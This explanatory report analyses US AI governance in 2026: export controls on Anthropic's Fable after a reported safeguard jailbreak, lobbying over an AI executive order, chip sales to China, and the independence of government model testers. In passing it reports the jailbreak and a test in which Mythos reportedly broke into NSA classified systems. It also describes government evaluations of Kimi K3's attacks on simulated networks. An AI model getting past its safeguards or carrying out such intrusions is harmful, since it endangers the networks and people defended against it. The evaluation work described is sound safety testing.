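Fortune and Wired give contradictory accounts of Bessent's role. Herrera and Nolan write in Fortune that he had been leading the administration's response to Mythos, and that his conversation with Jassy set off the events that led to the controls. Wired reported that he had "virtually no role" in restricting Anthropic.

The specific reporting supports Fortune's account. Politico reports that he was at the Friday meeting and on the calls with Amodei, and quotes what he said there. Half a dozen other people were on the calls and could have contradicted a false report. Wired gives a one-line judgement in a profile mainly about his views on Chinese AI, and doesn't describe the events of 12 June.

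Wired may still be right in a narrower sense. Trump authorised the restriction, Lutnick signed it, and Trump then put Lutnick in charge of what followed. Commerce and CAISI conducted most of the technical talks, while Bessent's department had a smaller part through its chief information officer, Sam Corcos. Bessent therefore probably mattered much less after Friday. But he probably mattered a great deal on Thursday and Friday, as the man Jassy told and one of the men who pressed Amodei, so "virtually no role" would still understate his part.

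### Would specialists have decided differently?

The NSA's reported position is the main evidence against the simplest criticism of the June decision, that people who didn't understand the technology panicked. If the Post is right, the NSA, one of the government's largest groups of computer security specialists, wanted emergency controls before Fable was public, and so before Amazon had found anything. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that the Post's sources were anonymous and that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the paper. It is convenient for Amazon if the government had already made up its mind. These are reasons for caution, though other outlets had separately reported the earlier threat of controls.

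A reported test of Mythos may explain the NSA's alarm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* says Senator Mark Warner told The Economist that the agency's head had briefed him on a controlled test in which Mythos broke into "almost all" of its classified systems within hours. The account had passed through several people by then and may have been exaggerated. It also concerns Mythos, while the June dispute was about how well Fable's safeguards restricted that ability. But someone who had watched such a test would not be easily reassured that a jailbreak was narrow.

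Specialists disagreed, roughly along the lines of their jobs. The NSA is concerned with foreign spies, and its own networks are a target. Moussouris and the signers of the open letter help companies find and repair flaws, and they had just lost their best tool for that work. The British testers found more than Amazon apparently did and published a summary, but there is no report that they asked anyone to withdraw the model. A decision by specialists would have depended heavily on which ones the president asked.

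Specialists would probably have changed the details. A machine-learning engineer would have known that perfect safeguards were not available, and anyone familiar with AI companies would have known how many of their researchers are foreign. The obvious technical question about Amazon's report was whether other models could do the same thing. Amodei and his colleagues told the officials on Friday that they could. He had an interest in saying so, and the officials were right not to take his word for it, but a competent team could probably have checked the claim in only hours. It is not clear whether anyone asked the NSA if other models could do the same thing, or only if the bypass worked.

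The government soon took a milder approach to a second developer, almost certainly OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 had been on hold. On 26 June the company released its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without receiving an export letter. Officials may have learned from the previous two weeks, or the company may have been easier to deal with, or both may be true.

Defenders of the officials would argue that the officials had a day to decide about a possible emergency. If the jailbreak had been as bad as they feared, a week of careful testing would have given attackers a week with the model. Shutting the model down before testing makes sense if the shutdown is short and errors are easy to reverse. But this shutdown lasted 18 days and cut off users around the world, including people using the model to defend networks.

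Technical knowledge may also have had little to do with the controls. Several officials openly disliked Anthropic after its quarrel with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls, though Sacks said the quarrel and the controls were unconnected. Sources on the government's side complained about the company's "lack of seriousness" at least as much as about the jailbreak, and one told Axios that the solution might simply be a change of attitude.

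### Does a leader's own experience improve the advice?

If officials can borrow knowledge from advisers, their own lack of it matters less. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), by the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders, tests a version of this idea: whether experienced advisers can make up for a president's inexperience in foreign policy. Its main evidence is a comparison of the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Dick Cheney, Colin Powell, Paul Wolfowitz and others held senior posts in both administrations. But George H. W. Bush had run the CIA and served as ambassador to the United Nations before he became president, while his son, George W. Bush, had been governor of Texas.

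Saunders argues that the advisers' experience did not transfer. Experienced leaders can monitor their advisers because they know which questions expose a weak plan, and advisers prepare more carefully when they expect those questions. Experienced leaders can also delegate without losing control of what their staff do, and they are better placed to seek a range of opinions. Under an inexperienced leader, confident advisers face less scrutiny, and the group is more likely to overlook risks. In her account, the elder Bush's team examined what could go wrong in Iraq much more thoroughly than the younger Bush's team.

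The argument implies that, in June 2026, putting more technical staff near Wiles and Bessent would not have been enough. Someone involved in the decision had to know that whether the bypass works is a different question from whether it gives an attacker anything new. The NSA could have answered either question, but it would naturally answer the one it was asked.

The argument applies only partly here. Saunders studied experience in making foreign policy, which is different from technical training. By her standard, neither Bessent nor Trump was a novice, since Bessent had spent decades judging specialists' claims under pressure and Trump was in his sixth year as president. But neither had any feel for this subject. It is also hard to say who would have had the right experience, because no government had ever withdrawn a frontier model. The officials in June also had only about a day to question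 their advisers, while both Bush administrations had months.

Her comparison is also limited because the 11 September attacks came between the two wars and the second war had a far more ambitious aim. Any president might have examined risks less carefully in 2003. Two cases can show how inexperience might do harm, but not how often it does. Her work is a good reason to look at what officials asked their advisers in June, but it doesn't establish that better-informed officials would have left Fable alone.

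### What evidence would settle it

A few documents would go a long way, and most of them presumably exist.

- **Amazon's report**, in enough detail for independent testers to repeat it on other models. If weaker models do as well, as Anthropic found, then officials acted on a claim that a quick test would have deflated.
- **The NSA's assessment and the time it was written.** If the agency compared Fable with other models before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and still advised a shutdown, officials with technical training would probably have done the same. If it only confirmed that the bypass worked, ignorance at the top looks much more important.
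- **Any test that CAISI ran before the letter.** Kessler's testimony implies that the government had made an assessment of its own. A dated record would show whether it came before the decision or was done to support it.
- **The options that reached Trump.** He may have seen a narrower one, such as pausing Fable alone or exempting Anthropic's staff, and rejected it. That would be a political choice, and more expertise wouldn't have altered it. If nobody drew up a narrower option, someone who knew the industry might have.

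The House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked for several of these things, including the technical evaluations and the results for other companies' models, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They offered to hear the answers in a classified session, so Lutnick could reply without making the jailbreak public.

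A second case would help almost as much. Suppose testers find a similar gap in a model as capable as Mythos 5, made by a company the administration likes. If officials with the same backgrounds respond with a few days of quiet technical meetings, the problem in June was mostly the relationship with Anthropic. If they send another export letter, the problem was more likely their understanding of the technology.

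## Private access to the president and the June 2026 executive order

Andy Jassy's warning about Fable in June 2026 pushed officials to act. Three weeks earlier, private calls to Trump had held up action. His staff had an executive order on AI and cybersecurity ready, but he refused to sign it. Twelve days later he signed a version with a shorter review period. Because the May draft leaked, anyone can compare the texts from before and after the calls, which is rarely possible in disputes about who influenced a policy.

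### Six weeks of drafting

The early proposals were stricter than anything Trump eventually saw. Vance and others had suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to serve national defence, according to *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, a September Bloomberg account carried by The Straits Times. Early versions of the order would have required developers to share their models before release. By early May, the New York Times had reported plans for a working group of executives and officials. White House staff had already briefed leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*.

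Officials then argued over how much to require. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* that some wanted to vet every new model, while others wanted vetting only as a condition of government contracts. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, publicly suggested an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, saying Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers," according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Meanwhile, Commerce and the intelligence agencies fought over who would do the testing.

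By 21 May the draft order's terms were voluntary. Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw (2026), in *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount*, credit the draft to Wiles, her deputy Walker Barrett, science adviser Michael Kratsios and Cairncross, who worked on it "over the last month" with input from AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that the negotiations took months. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, so the drafting after that took at most about six weeks, though talks about oversight may have started earlier.

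Bloomberg's sources name Kratsios and Sacks as leaders of the camp that thinks regulation stifles innovation, so at least one sceptic of regulation helped to write the draft. Anthropic and OpenAI knew what was in it and favoured it. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to Trump asking for a stronger measure, compulsory government approval of dangerous models.

### The calls of 20 and 21 May

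Sacks had also had a chance to object. Earlier that week Kratsios, Cairncross and Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, briefed him on the order. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which retells a Washington Post story, reports that he said he could live with it but wanted a shorter review. Late on Wednesday 20 May he began raising objections. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* cites a senior White House official who told Politico that Sacks phoned Trump on Thursday morning without telling anyone, including his own staff. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already in the air.

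Mint lists the arguments that Sacks and the executives made, and what officials said in reply:

- **Voluntary in name only.** Companies would seek clearance whatever the text said, for fear of what might happen if they didn't. The drafters had already added a clause ruling out mandatory licensing.
- **Small updates.** Sacks thought the review could hold up even minor changes to existing models. Officials said it wouldn't apply to them. The draft doesn't mention updates at all, so this would have depended on how officials applied it.
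- **Future presidents.** A later administration could turn the system into a weapon. Officials answered that a later administration wouldn't be bound by this order anyway.
- **China.** Long reviews could cost the United States its lead. Some officials thought the greater danger was that China would use newly released American models to attack American infrastructure.

The evidence that Sacks changed Trump's mind is much stronger than the evidence that the other callers did. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, like Sacks, spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But Musk wrote that he spoke to Trump after the decision and didn't know what the order contained, according to Enikos' *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on the Post's story. One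 of the Post's sources also said Trump's calls with Musk and Zuckerberg came later on Thursday, after he had spoken with Sacks and other industry leaders.

Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios' sources said he "just hates regulation." Politico also heard that several chief executives couldn't attend the signing and were sending deputies, which would have weakened the photo opportunity. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) reports his public explanation, which was that "we're leading China" and he didn't want to get in the way of that. This was almost exactly Sacks's argument, but Trump had been saying the same about AI since he returned to office, so it doesn't show that he got it from Sacks that morning.

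### How the order came back

Private access also helped revive the order. Executives at several of the largest AI firms told the administration that their models would keep getting more powerful and that it couldn't put off a policy forever, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Aides worked through the weekend. Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting on Monday 1 June, and this time Sacks dialled in, so his opponents heard his arguments. Trump decided there was enough industry support for a 30-day review and approved the order that night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and he signed the order in private.

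### What changed between the two texts

The comparison below uses the draft printed in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* and the order the White House published.

| Provision | May draft | Order of 2 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government access to a powerful model before trusted partners get it | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
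| Clause ruling out mandatory licensing | Included | Included, in the same words |
| Who decides which models are covered | NSA director | NSA director |
| Commerce's part in designing the system | Consultation with the head of its standards agency | Consultation with the commerce secretary, through the head of that agency |
| Treasury's cybersecurity clearinghouse | 30 days to set up | 30 days to set up |
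| Defence of government networks, and prosecution of AI-enabled hacking | Included | Included, with no change of substance |

The only substantive changes were to the length of the review and the role of the commerce secretary. The others were wording edits, such as replacing "U.S." with "United States."

Some press accounts gave Sacks too much credit for this. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that Sacks had secured the shorter window, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models, and that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the clause against licensing. But all of these except the shorter window were already in the May draft. The first versions were compulsory, so Sacks or Baasch may have won the other provisions earlier, during the drafting rather than through the call.

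Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, called the signed order a "minor win" for the industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war," as BGR told its clients. That seems about right, though the one concession, 30 days instead of 90, was worth having, since some companies had asked for 14.

### Did the call correct a mistake?

There is a decent case that 90 days was too long. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, support the draft but concede that a developer that took part would ship later than one that didn't. They also doubt that CAISI could have kept up, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that often sides with the industry, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. A president who hears these objections and asks for a shorter period is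 doing his job, and if his staff had told him only that everyone was content, Sacks corrected that account.

However, the government doesn't seem to have learned anything new from the call. Companies had already asked for a shorter review, as had Sacks when officials briefed him, and the drafters had foreseen the complaint about licensing. But on the call, Trump heard the objection without the officials who could have answered it. He dropped the whole order when he could have changed one number, which he did twelve days later.

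The calls also left in place the most obvious oddity in the draft, Treasury's lead role. A technology industry source asked Axios what expertise Treasury had in finding software flaws. After the signing, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* made a similar point, that agencies with much of the government's cyber expertise had only consulting roles. Nobody has reported that Sacks, Musk or Zuckerberg raised this with Trump.

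Sacks's prediction about "voluntary" review has held up fairly well. After Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, both Anthropic and OpenAI behaved as if the order were mandatory, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. But the pressure came from export law, which Commerce could have used without the executive order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that abandoning the order would leave government access to models dependent on back channels, with no stable rules. The signed order hasn't fixed that problem either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it.

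The call probably led to a somewhat better number, though through a worse method. The harm was small because Wiles and Bessent got the order back within two weeks. They might have failed if large AI companies had not also wanted an order.

### The industry-funded standards body

In July Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, set out his plan for a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokers pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* sets out the main terms of the AI version:

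- AI developers would fund it, with the US government behind it.
- It would test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deceptive behaviour.
- Independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board.
- Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States.
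- The rules would cover Chinese models and open ones too, but not start-ups' or academic systems.

The analogy is imperfect because FINRA has little to do with approving new investments before brokers sell them, but advance approval was the main point of Hassabis's plan. His proposal would also eventually be tougher than the June order, because testing would become compulsory.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI signalled support. Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with the aim but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block models. Inside the government, Bessent helped draft a version. In mid-August officials presented the idea to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

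Trump then phoned Zuckerberg. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*, which carries an agency report of a Politico story, dates the call to the week of 17 August. Zuckerberg said he opposed the plan. Someone briefed on the conversation said Zuckerberg didn't ask Trump to reverse it and only urged that anyone appointed to the body share Trump's light-touch approach. Huang and Musk also told Trump they worried that the body might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Trump didn't agree to set it up.

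Musk's role shows how little public statements can reveal. In July he publicly endorsed Hassabis's framework as a starting point, but by September a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times listed him among the executives who had stalled the plan in private. He may have disliked the government's version, or changed his mind. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that he also backed an alternative from Sacks, a voluntary association like the one that represents the film studios. Neither option would have put the government in charge, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*.

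#### Was there reviewed work to undo?

The case for interference is weaker for the standards body than for the order in May. The order had been through the agencies and was ready to sign, while the standards body was still at the drafting stage, according to some of Bloomberg's sources. It is normal for a president to ask for outside opinions on an early proposal, and Zuckerberg did not place the call.

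The objections also had some substance. A body paid for by the leading developers could well write rules that suit them. Zuckerberg argued in an August essay that delaying a release by a month would "add significant risk" to America's lead over China. His claim is more a slogan than an estimate, but it is a direct argument against a 30-day review.

The problem was unequal access to Trump. According to published accounts, Hassabis briefed White House staff, while his opponents talked to the president. If Trump never heard Hassabis answer the point about concentrated power, he heard only the better-connected side of an argument between competitors. The opponents' remedy also didn't fit their objection. If they worried that three companies would control the appointments, it would have been natural to ask for safeguards on appointments, such as the independent majority Hassabis had proposed,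 but Zuckerberg asked for appointees who agreed with Trump.

Within weeks Zuckerberg was writing the policy himself. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea for an industry accord came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at the state dinner for Xi Jinping in September. Zuckerberg talked to Huang and circulated a draft. On 29 September executives agreed to it over lunch at the White House, and Trump signed it. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks developers for four layers of safety controls but sets no penalties or deadlines. Nadella and Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign.

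This is the clearest evidence of an executive shaping AI policy in 2026. Semafor had the story from one source and confirmed it with two more, Politico found five people who supported the account, and Zuckerberg defended the result to reporters outside the White House, calling it "a start." Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped with the text. Still, in September an executive wrote the draft and officials commented on it, which reversed the usual order seen in May, when officials drafted and executives objected.

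### Huang and the chip sales to China

Huang's meetings with Trump in 2025 concerned a product he sells, which makes his interest plainer than in the argument over the standards body. They also offer several decisions to compare over one year:

- **April.** Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. On 9 April NPR reported that the White House had then dropped a plan to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. The same day, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders.
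- **July.** Huang met Trump on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.
- **August.** They met again on 6 August, and licences began to follow within days. On 11 August Trump confirmed the terms. Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had talked him down.
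- **October.** Trump said he would discuss Blackwell, Nvidia's much more advanced line of chips, with Xi in South Korea. Afterwards he said it hadn't come up. The Wall Street Journal reported that Marco Rubio, Howard Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had all advised against allowing the sales.
- **December.** Huang met Trump on 3 December. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government. Blackwell and its successor stayed off limits. Commerce wrote the policy into a regulation in January 2026 that required independent testing and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

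Huang saw Trump often, so almost any decision on chips would have come soon after a meeting. The timing of the July, August and December decisions is therefore weak evidence of his influence. Lutnick also gave another explanation for the July decision on the H20, saying it was part of a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. The August discount is the strongest evidence, because Trump himself described the bargaining, but there Huang affected only the price of a licence that the government had already promised him.

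Access to the president was not enough in April or October. In April, Huang lost even though he had just been to dinner, and the NPR report shows the risk of crediting a dinner with a decision before the decision is final. In October, officials who shared a position prevailed over an executive who could reach the president whenever he liked. In May 2026, by contrast, officials were still arguing among themselves on the Wednesday night before the signing. Access probably matters most when the president's advisers are divided.

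### Donations and the complaint about phone calls

The officials' complaint that the sector is divided and that executives call Trump directly is only partly fair. Meta and OpenAI disagree because they have different businesses, and they would disagree in a formal hearing too. But an executive who expects to speak privately with the president later has little reason to make concessions to the president's staff now, as Sacks's change of mind in May suggests. The executives complain in turn that it is hard to plan for a policy that keeps starting and stopping.

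Donations can't explain which companies got their way with Trump, because donors were on both sides. Besides the gifts from Huang and the Brockmans, Meta and other large technology companies have made pledges for the White House ballroom, and Altman has repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump. OpenAI supported the May draft, which Trump cancelled, and Hassabis's plan, which he didn't adopt. Meta opposed both, and got its way on Hassabis's plan and, for twelve days, on the draft. Donations may explain why these companies were in the conversation at all, which could matter more. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. Bannon's group argued for such testing in a public letter, but the order Trump signed was voluntary.

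Private access to Trump did not always get people what they wanted in 2026. Sacks was on the phone with him on 1 June, and Trump still approved the order that night. Allies in the industry are also less useful to a president when voters dislike the industry. In November the White House called off a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang. Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, linked this to the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections, after a campaign in which AI had become unpopular.

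### What would show that access changed an outcome

A call followed by a decision is weak evidence. To show that the call changed something, one would want to know:

- what the president intended to do beforehand, ideally from a dated paper or a scheduled signing;
- what the caller said, and whether it was new to him;
- whether officials who disagreed had a chance to answer;
- what changed in the text afterwards, line by line;
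- how often similar calls achieved nothing.

The May order does well on the first and fourth of these, so it is reasonable to say that the calls, especially Sacks's, delayed the order and probably cut the review from 90 days to 30. What Sacks said is publicly known only from other people's summaries. Trump's remark about the 15 per cent is good evidence on the price of the chip sales, but there is much less evidence on the decision to sell.

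Failed calls are the hardest to count, because reporters seldom write about an executive who rang the president and changed nothing. Political scientists avoid this problem by choosing the issues before they know who won. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 Washington issues chosen this way. It found that the side with more money won only slightly more often, and that the side defending existing policy had a large advantage. This fits 2026 fairly well. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang mostly asked Trump not to do something, which is the easier request, and the accord that Zuckerberg did get him to sign imposed no enforceable obligations.

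Whatever officials showed Trump in mid-August would be the most useful document for judging whether the calls ended the plan for a standards body. If it included an announcement date and his provisional agreement, they probably did. If it was a sketch that he had already received without enthusiasm, Zuckerberg was agreeing with doubts Trump already had when he phoned him looking for agreement.

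## Independence of government model testers in the United States and Britain

Government tests let officials check what executives tell them in private, but only if the testers can report an unwelcome result.

The American and British testing bodies are offices inside government departments and lack the independence of a court. Each needs a company's consent to examine a model before release. In practice, their independence depends on who can replace their leaders, stop their reports or cut their funding.

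### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction and placed it in NIST, the federal standards agency. Leading developers agreed to voluntary testing, and the institute ran a joint evaluation with its British counterpart, as NIST announced at the time.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, announced her departure in early February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. NIST's director had already left, and Fortune (2025) reported fears that layoffs would cripple the institute. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

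The new name dropped "safety", but much of the work continued. The centre kept its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

CAISI's second renaming, in autumn 2026, probably had little to do with the testers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's AI Security Center changed its name too.

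The centre's official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it two jobs that are in tension. It leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also supposed to be industry's main point of contact in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It therefore defends the overseas interests of American companies whose models it tests.

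Congress had not written any of these duties into law when Transformer examined the centre in July. A commerce secretary could therefore rename it or narrow its mission without approval from outside the executive branch.

### Two directors in one spring

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, and replaced him within days. The accounts of how this happened conflict:

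- The Wall Street Journal, in a story republished as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign days after he started. Some officials felt the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic.
- Commerce told Mitchell that it had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through the paperwork for new staff.

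The department's account does not mention the White House or give a reason. The feud looks like a better explanation than Burns's conflict of interest. That conflict was a reasonable objection, since he had just left Anthropic and would have been judging its models and those of its competitors. But officials must have known this when they chose him, and they could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic.

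His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary. But when the department announced Fall as the centre's next director in April, it said he would bring "the scientific leadership needed" and did not mention a short stay.

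There is fairly good evidence that the White House pressured Burns to leave, but the evidence that it pressured Fall is thin. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted both men. But earlier in the same letter, Khanna (2026) wrote that Fall had resigned.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting director since Fall left. He had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier and still runs that agency. Commerce expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but in November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had none. Raman is technically qualified, but he is not well placed to fight the White House over a report because he holds two jobs, one of them provisionally.

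### The halt in published assessments

On 5 May Commerce announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the centre test new models before release. Six days later the announcement was gone from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Journal later reported that White House officials had wanted it taken down until they finished the executive order.

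About a week after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. The Journal's sources said testing continued internally, and two people familiar with the centre also told Transformer that it continued, although Semafor had described a halt to the testing itself. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before officials forced the model offline, with little effect on the decision.

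Some officials read the instruction as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over evaluation. They were annoyed because they thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. A pause was also reasonable while the government decided which results to classify, though that reason was weaker by September because the White House had finished its testing framework in August.

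The halt was never complete, as the centre published two assessments in July, both of Chinese models whose weights anyone could download. In the first, the centre found that GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, was probably the most capable model of that kind when it came out. Its general abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier (CAISI, 2026).

The second was a joint test with the British institute, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers published it on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. They had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts.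 It also tried to take over a browser's software by exploiting 41 known flaws, but never managed to run its own code there, which the best models did about half the time. The testers reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from trying any of this.

These reports were useful and weren't propaganda. An administration that wanted only flattering comparisons would hardly have published the GLM-5.2 result. But even accurate reports can mislead if officials choose which countries' models to report on. In early December, a news list on NIST's website showed no later assessment of any model, Chinese or American, though the list is incomplete and omits the GLM-5.2 result.

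Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the centre was to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate." Its latest assessments seem to have dropped this testing, according to press reports cited by Khanna, who complained about the change.

The centre still tells companies how to test and respond, but it has mostly stopped publishing its own test results. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), voluntary guidance on what developers should do when an AI agent takes serious actions that nobody told it to take. It has also asked for comments, until February 2027, on a draft about measuring how much a model helps someone do harm. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped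 publishing its research."

### What Congress asked

Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its findings as far as possible. He supported a large role for the NSA, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that earlier ones had made businesses aware of security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The centre published findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the next month, though there is no evidence that his letter was the reason.

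In August, five Senate Democrats questioned the administration's "opaque standards" for judging how risky a model is, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Senator Warner's office. The copy of their letter posted by Senator Schiff's office (2026) is addressed to Rubio, Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles, Kratsios and Cairncross. It is not addressed to the head of the testing centre or the director of the NSA, which suggests that the senators expected politicians and White House staff to answer.

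Ten days later Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the deleted web page and the blocked reports, and to reply by 1 September.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the story, whose only source for the plan itself is one White House official. That official blamed poor coordination with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the White House had helped run the centre, with the commerce secretary's agreement, since about the time it lost Burns.

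Kratsios had not always seen the centre as essential. In mid-2025, when its future was also in doubt, he said the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could evaluate chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI, according to Horizon.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions. This may be the October plan, described by different people, or a looser arrangement that replaced it. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions.

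A formal move would have made clear who the three officials' boss was. Under the informal arrangement, Lutnick remains responsible on paper, but someone else could ask to see a draft or suggest leaving out a paragraph without any document recording it. The people on the other side of the arrangement have also changed, with Clayton standing in for Cairncross since November.

### How much of the fear has evidence behind it

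Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, but there is no public evidence that anyone has altered one. The centre kept testing American models after it stopped publishing, so officials have withheld some results, though it is unknown whether any of them were embarrassing. The critics therefore have more reason to worry about suppression than falsification. Suppression is also easier, since it only requires telling people not to publish.

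The halt to the reports in June looks more like the result of secrecy and a dispute over authority than a favour to the industry, so the critics may be wrong about who benefits. Cairncross, who helped to stop the reports, wanted security to play a larger part in evaluating models. OpenAI was lobbying to protect the centre and give it more resources and responsibilities. Sacks, the best-known ally of companies that dislike regulation, was warning about overzealous testing, whoever ran it. A White House that can stop reports for security reasons can also stop them to help a company, but it has not been shown to have done so.

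OpenAI's support raises a separate doubt about the centre's independence. Companies worry that national security officials might call a model risky and slow its release, so they have a reason to prefer a civilian tester they know. That preference doesn't make the centre lenient, but OpenAI is one of its most vocal defenders and the centre tests OpenAI's models. A small office that needs allies may find it hard to offend a company that defends it.

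Supporters of the change reasonably argue that it could make the centre more prominent. Distance from the White House did not give the centre much influence in June, when, according to Transformer, it was peripheral to the decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI. No law requires anyone in government or at the companies to listen to it. An official who works near the decision-makers might at least be included in their discussions.

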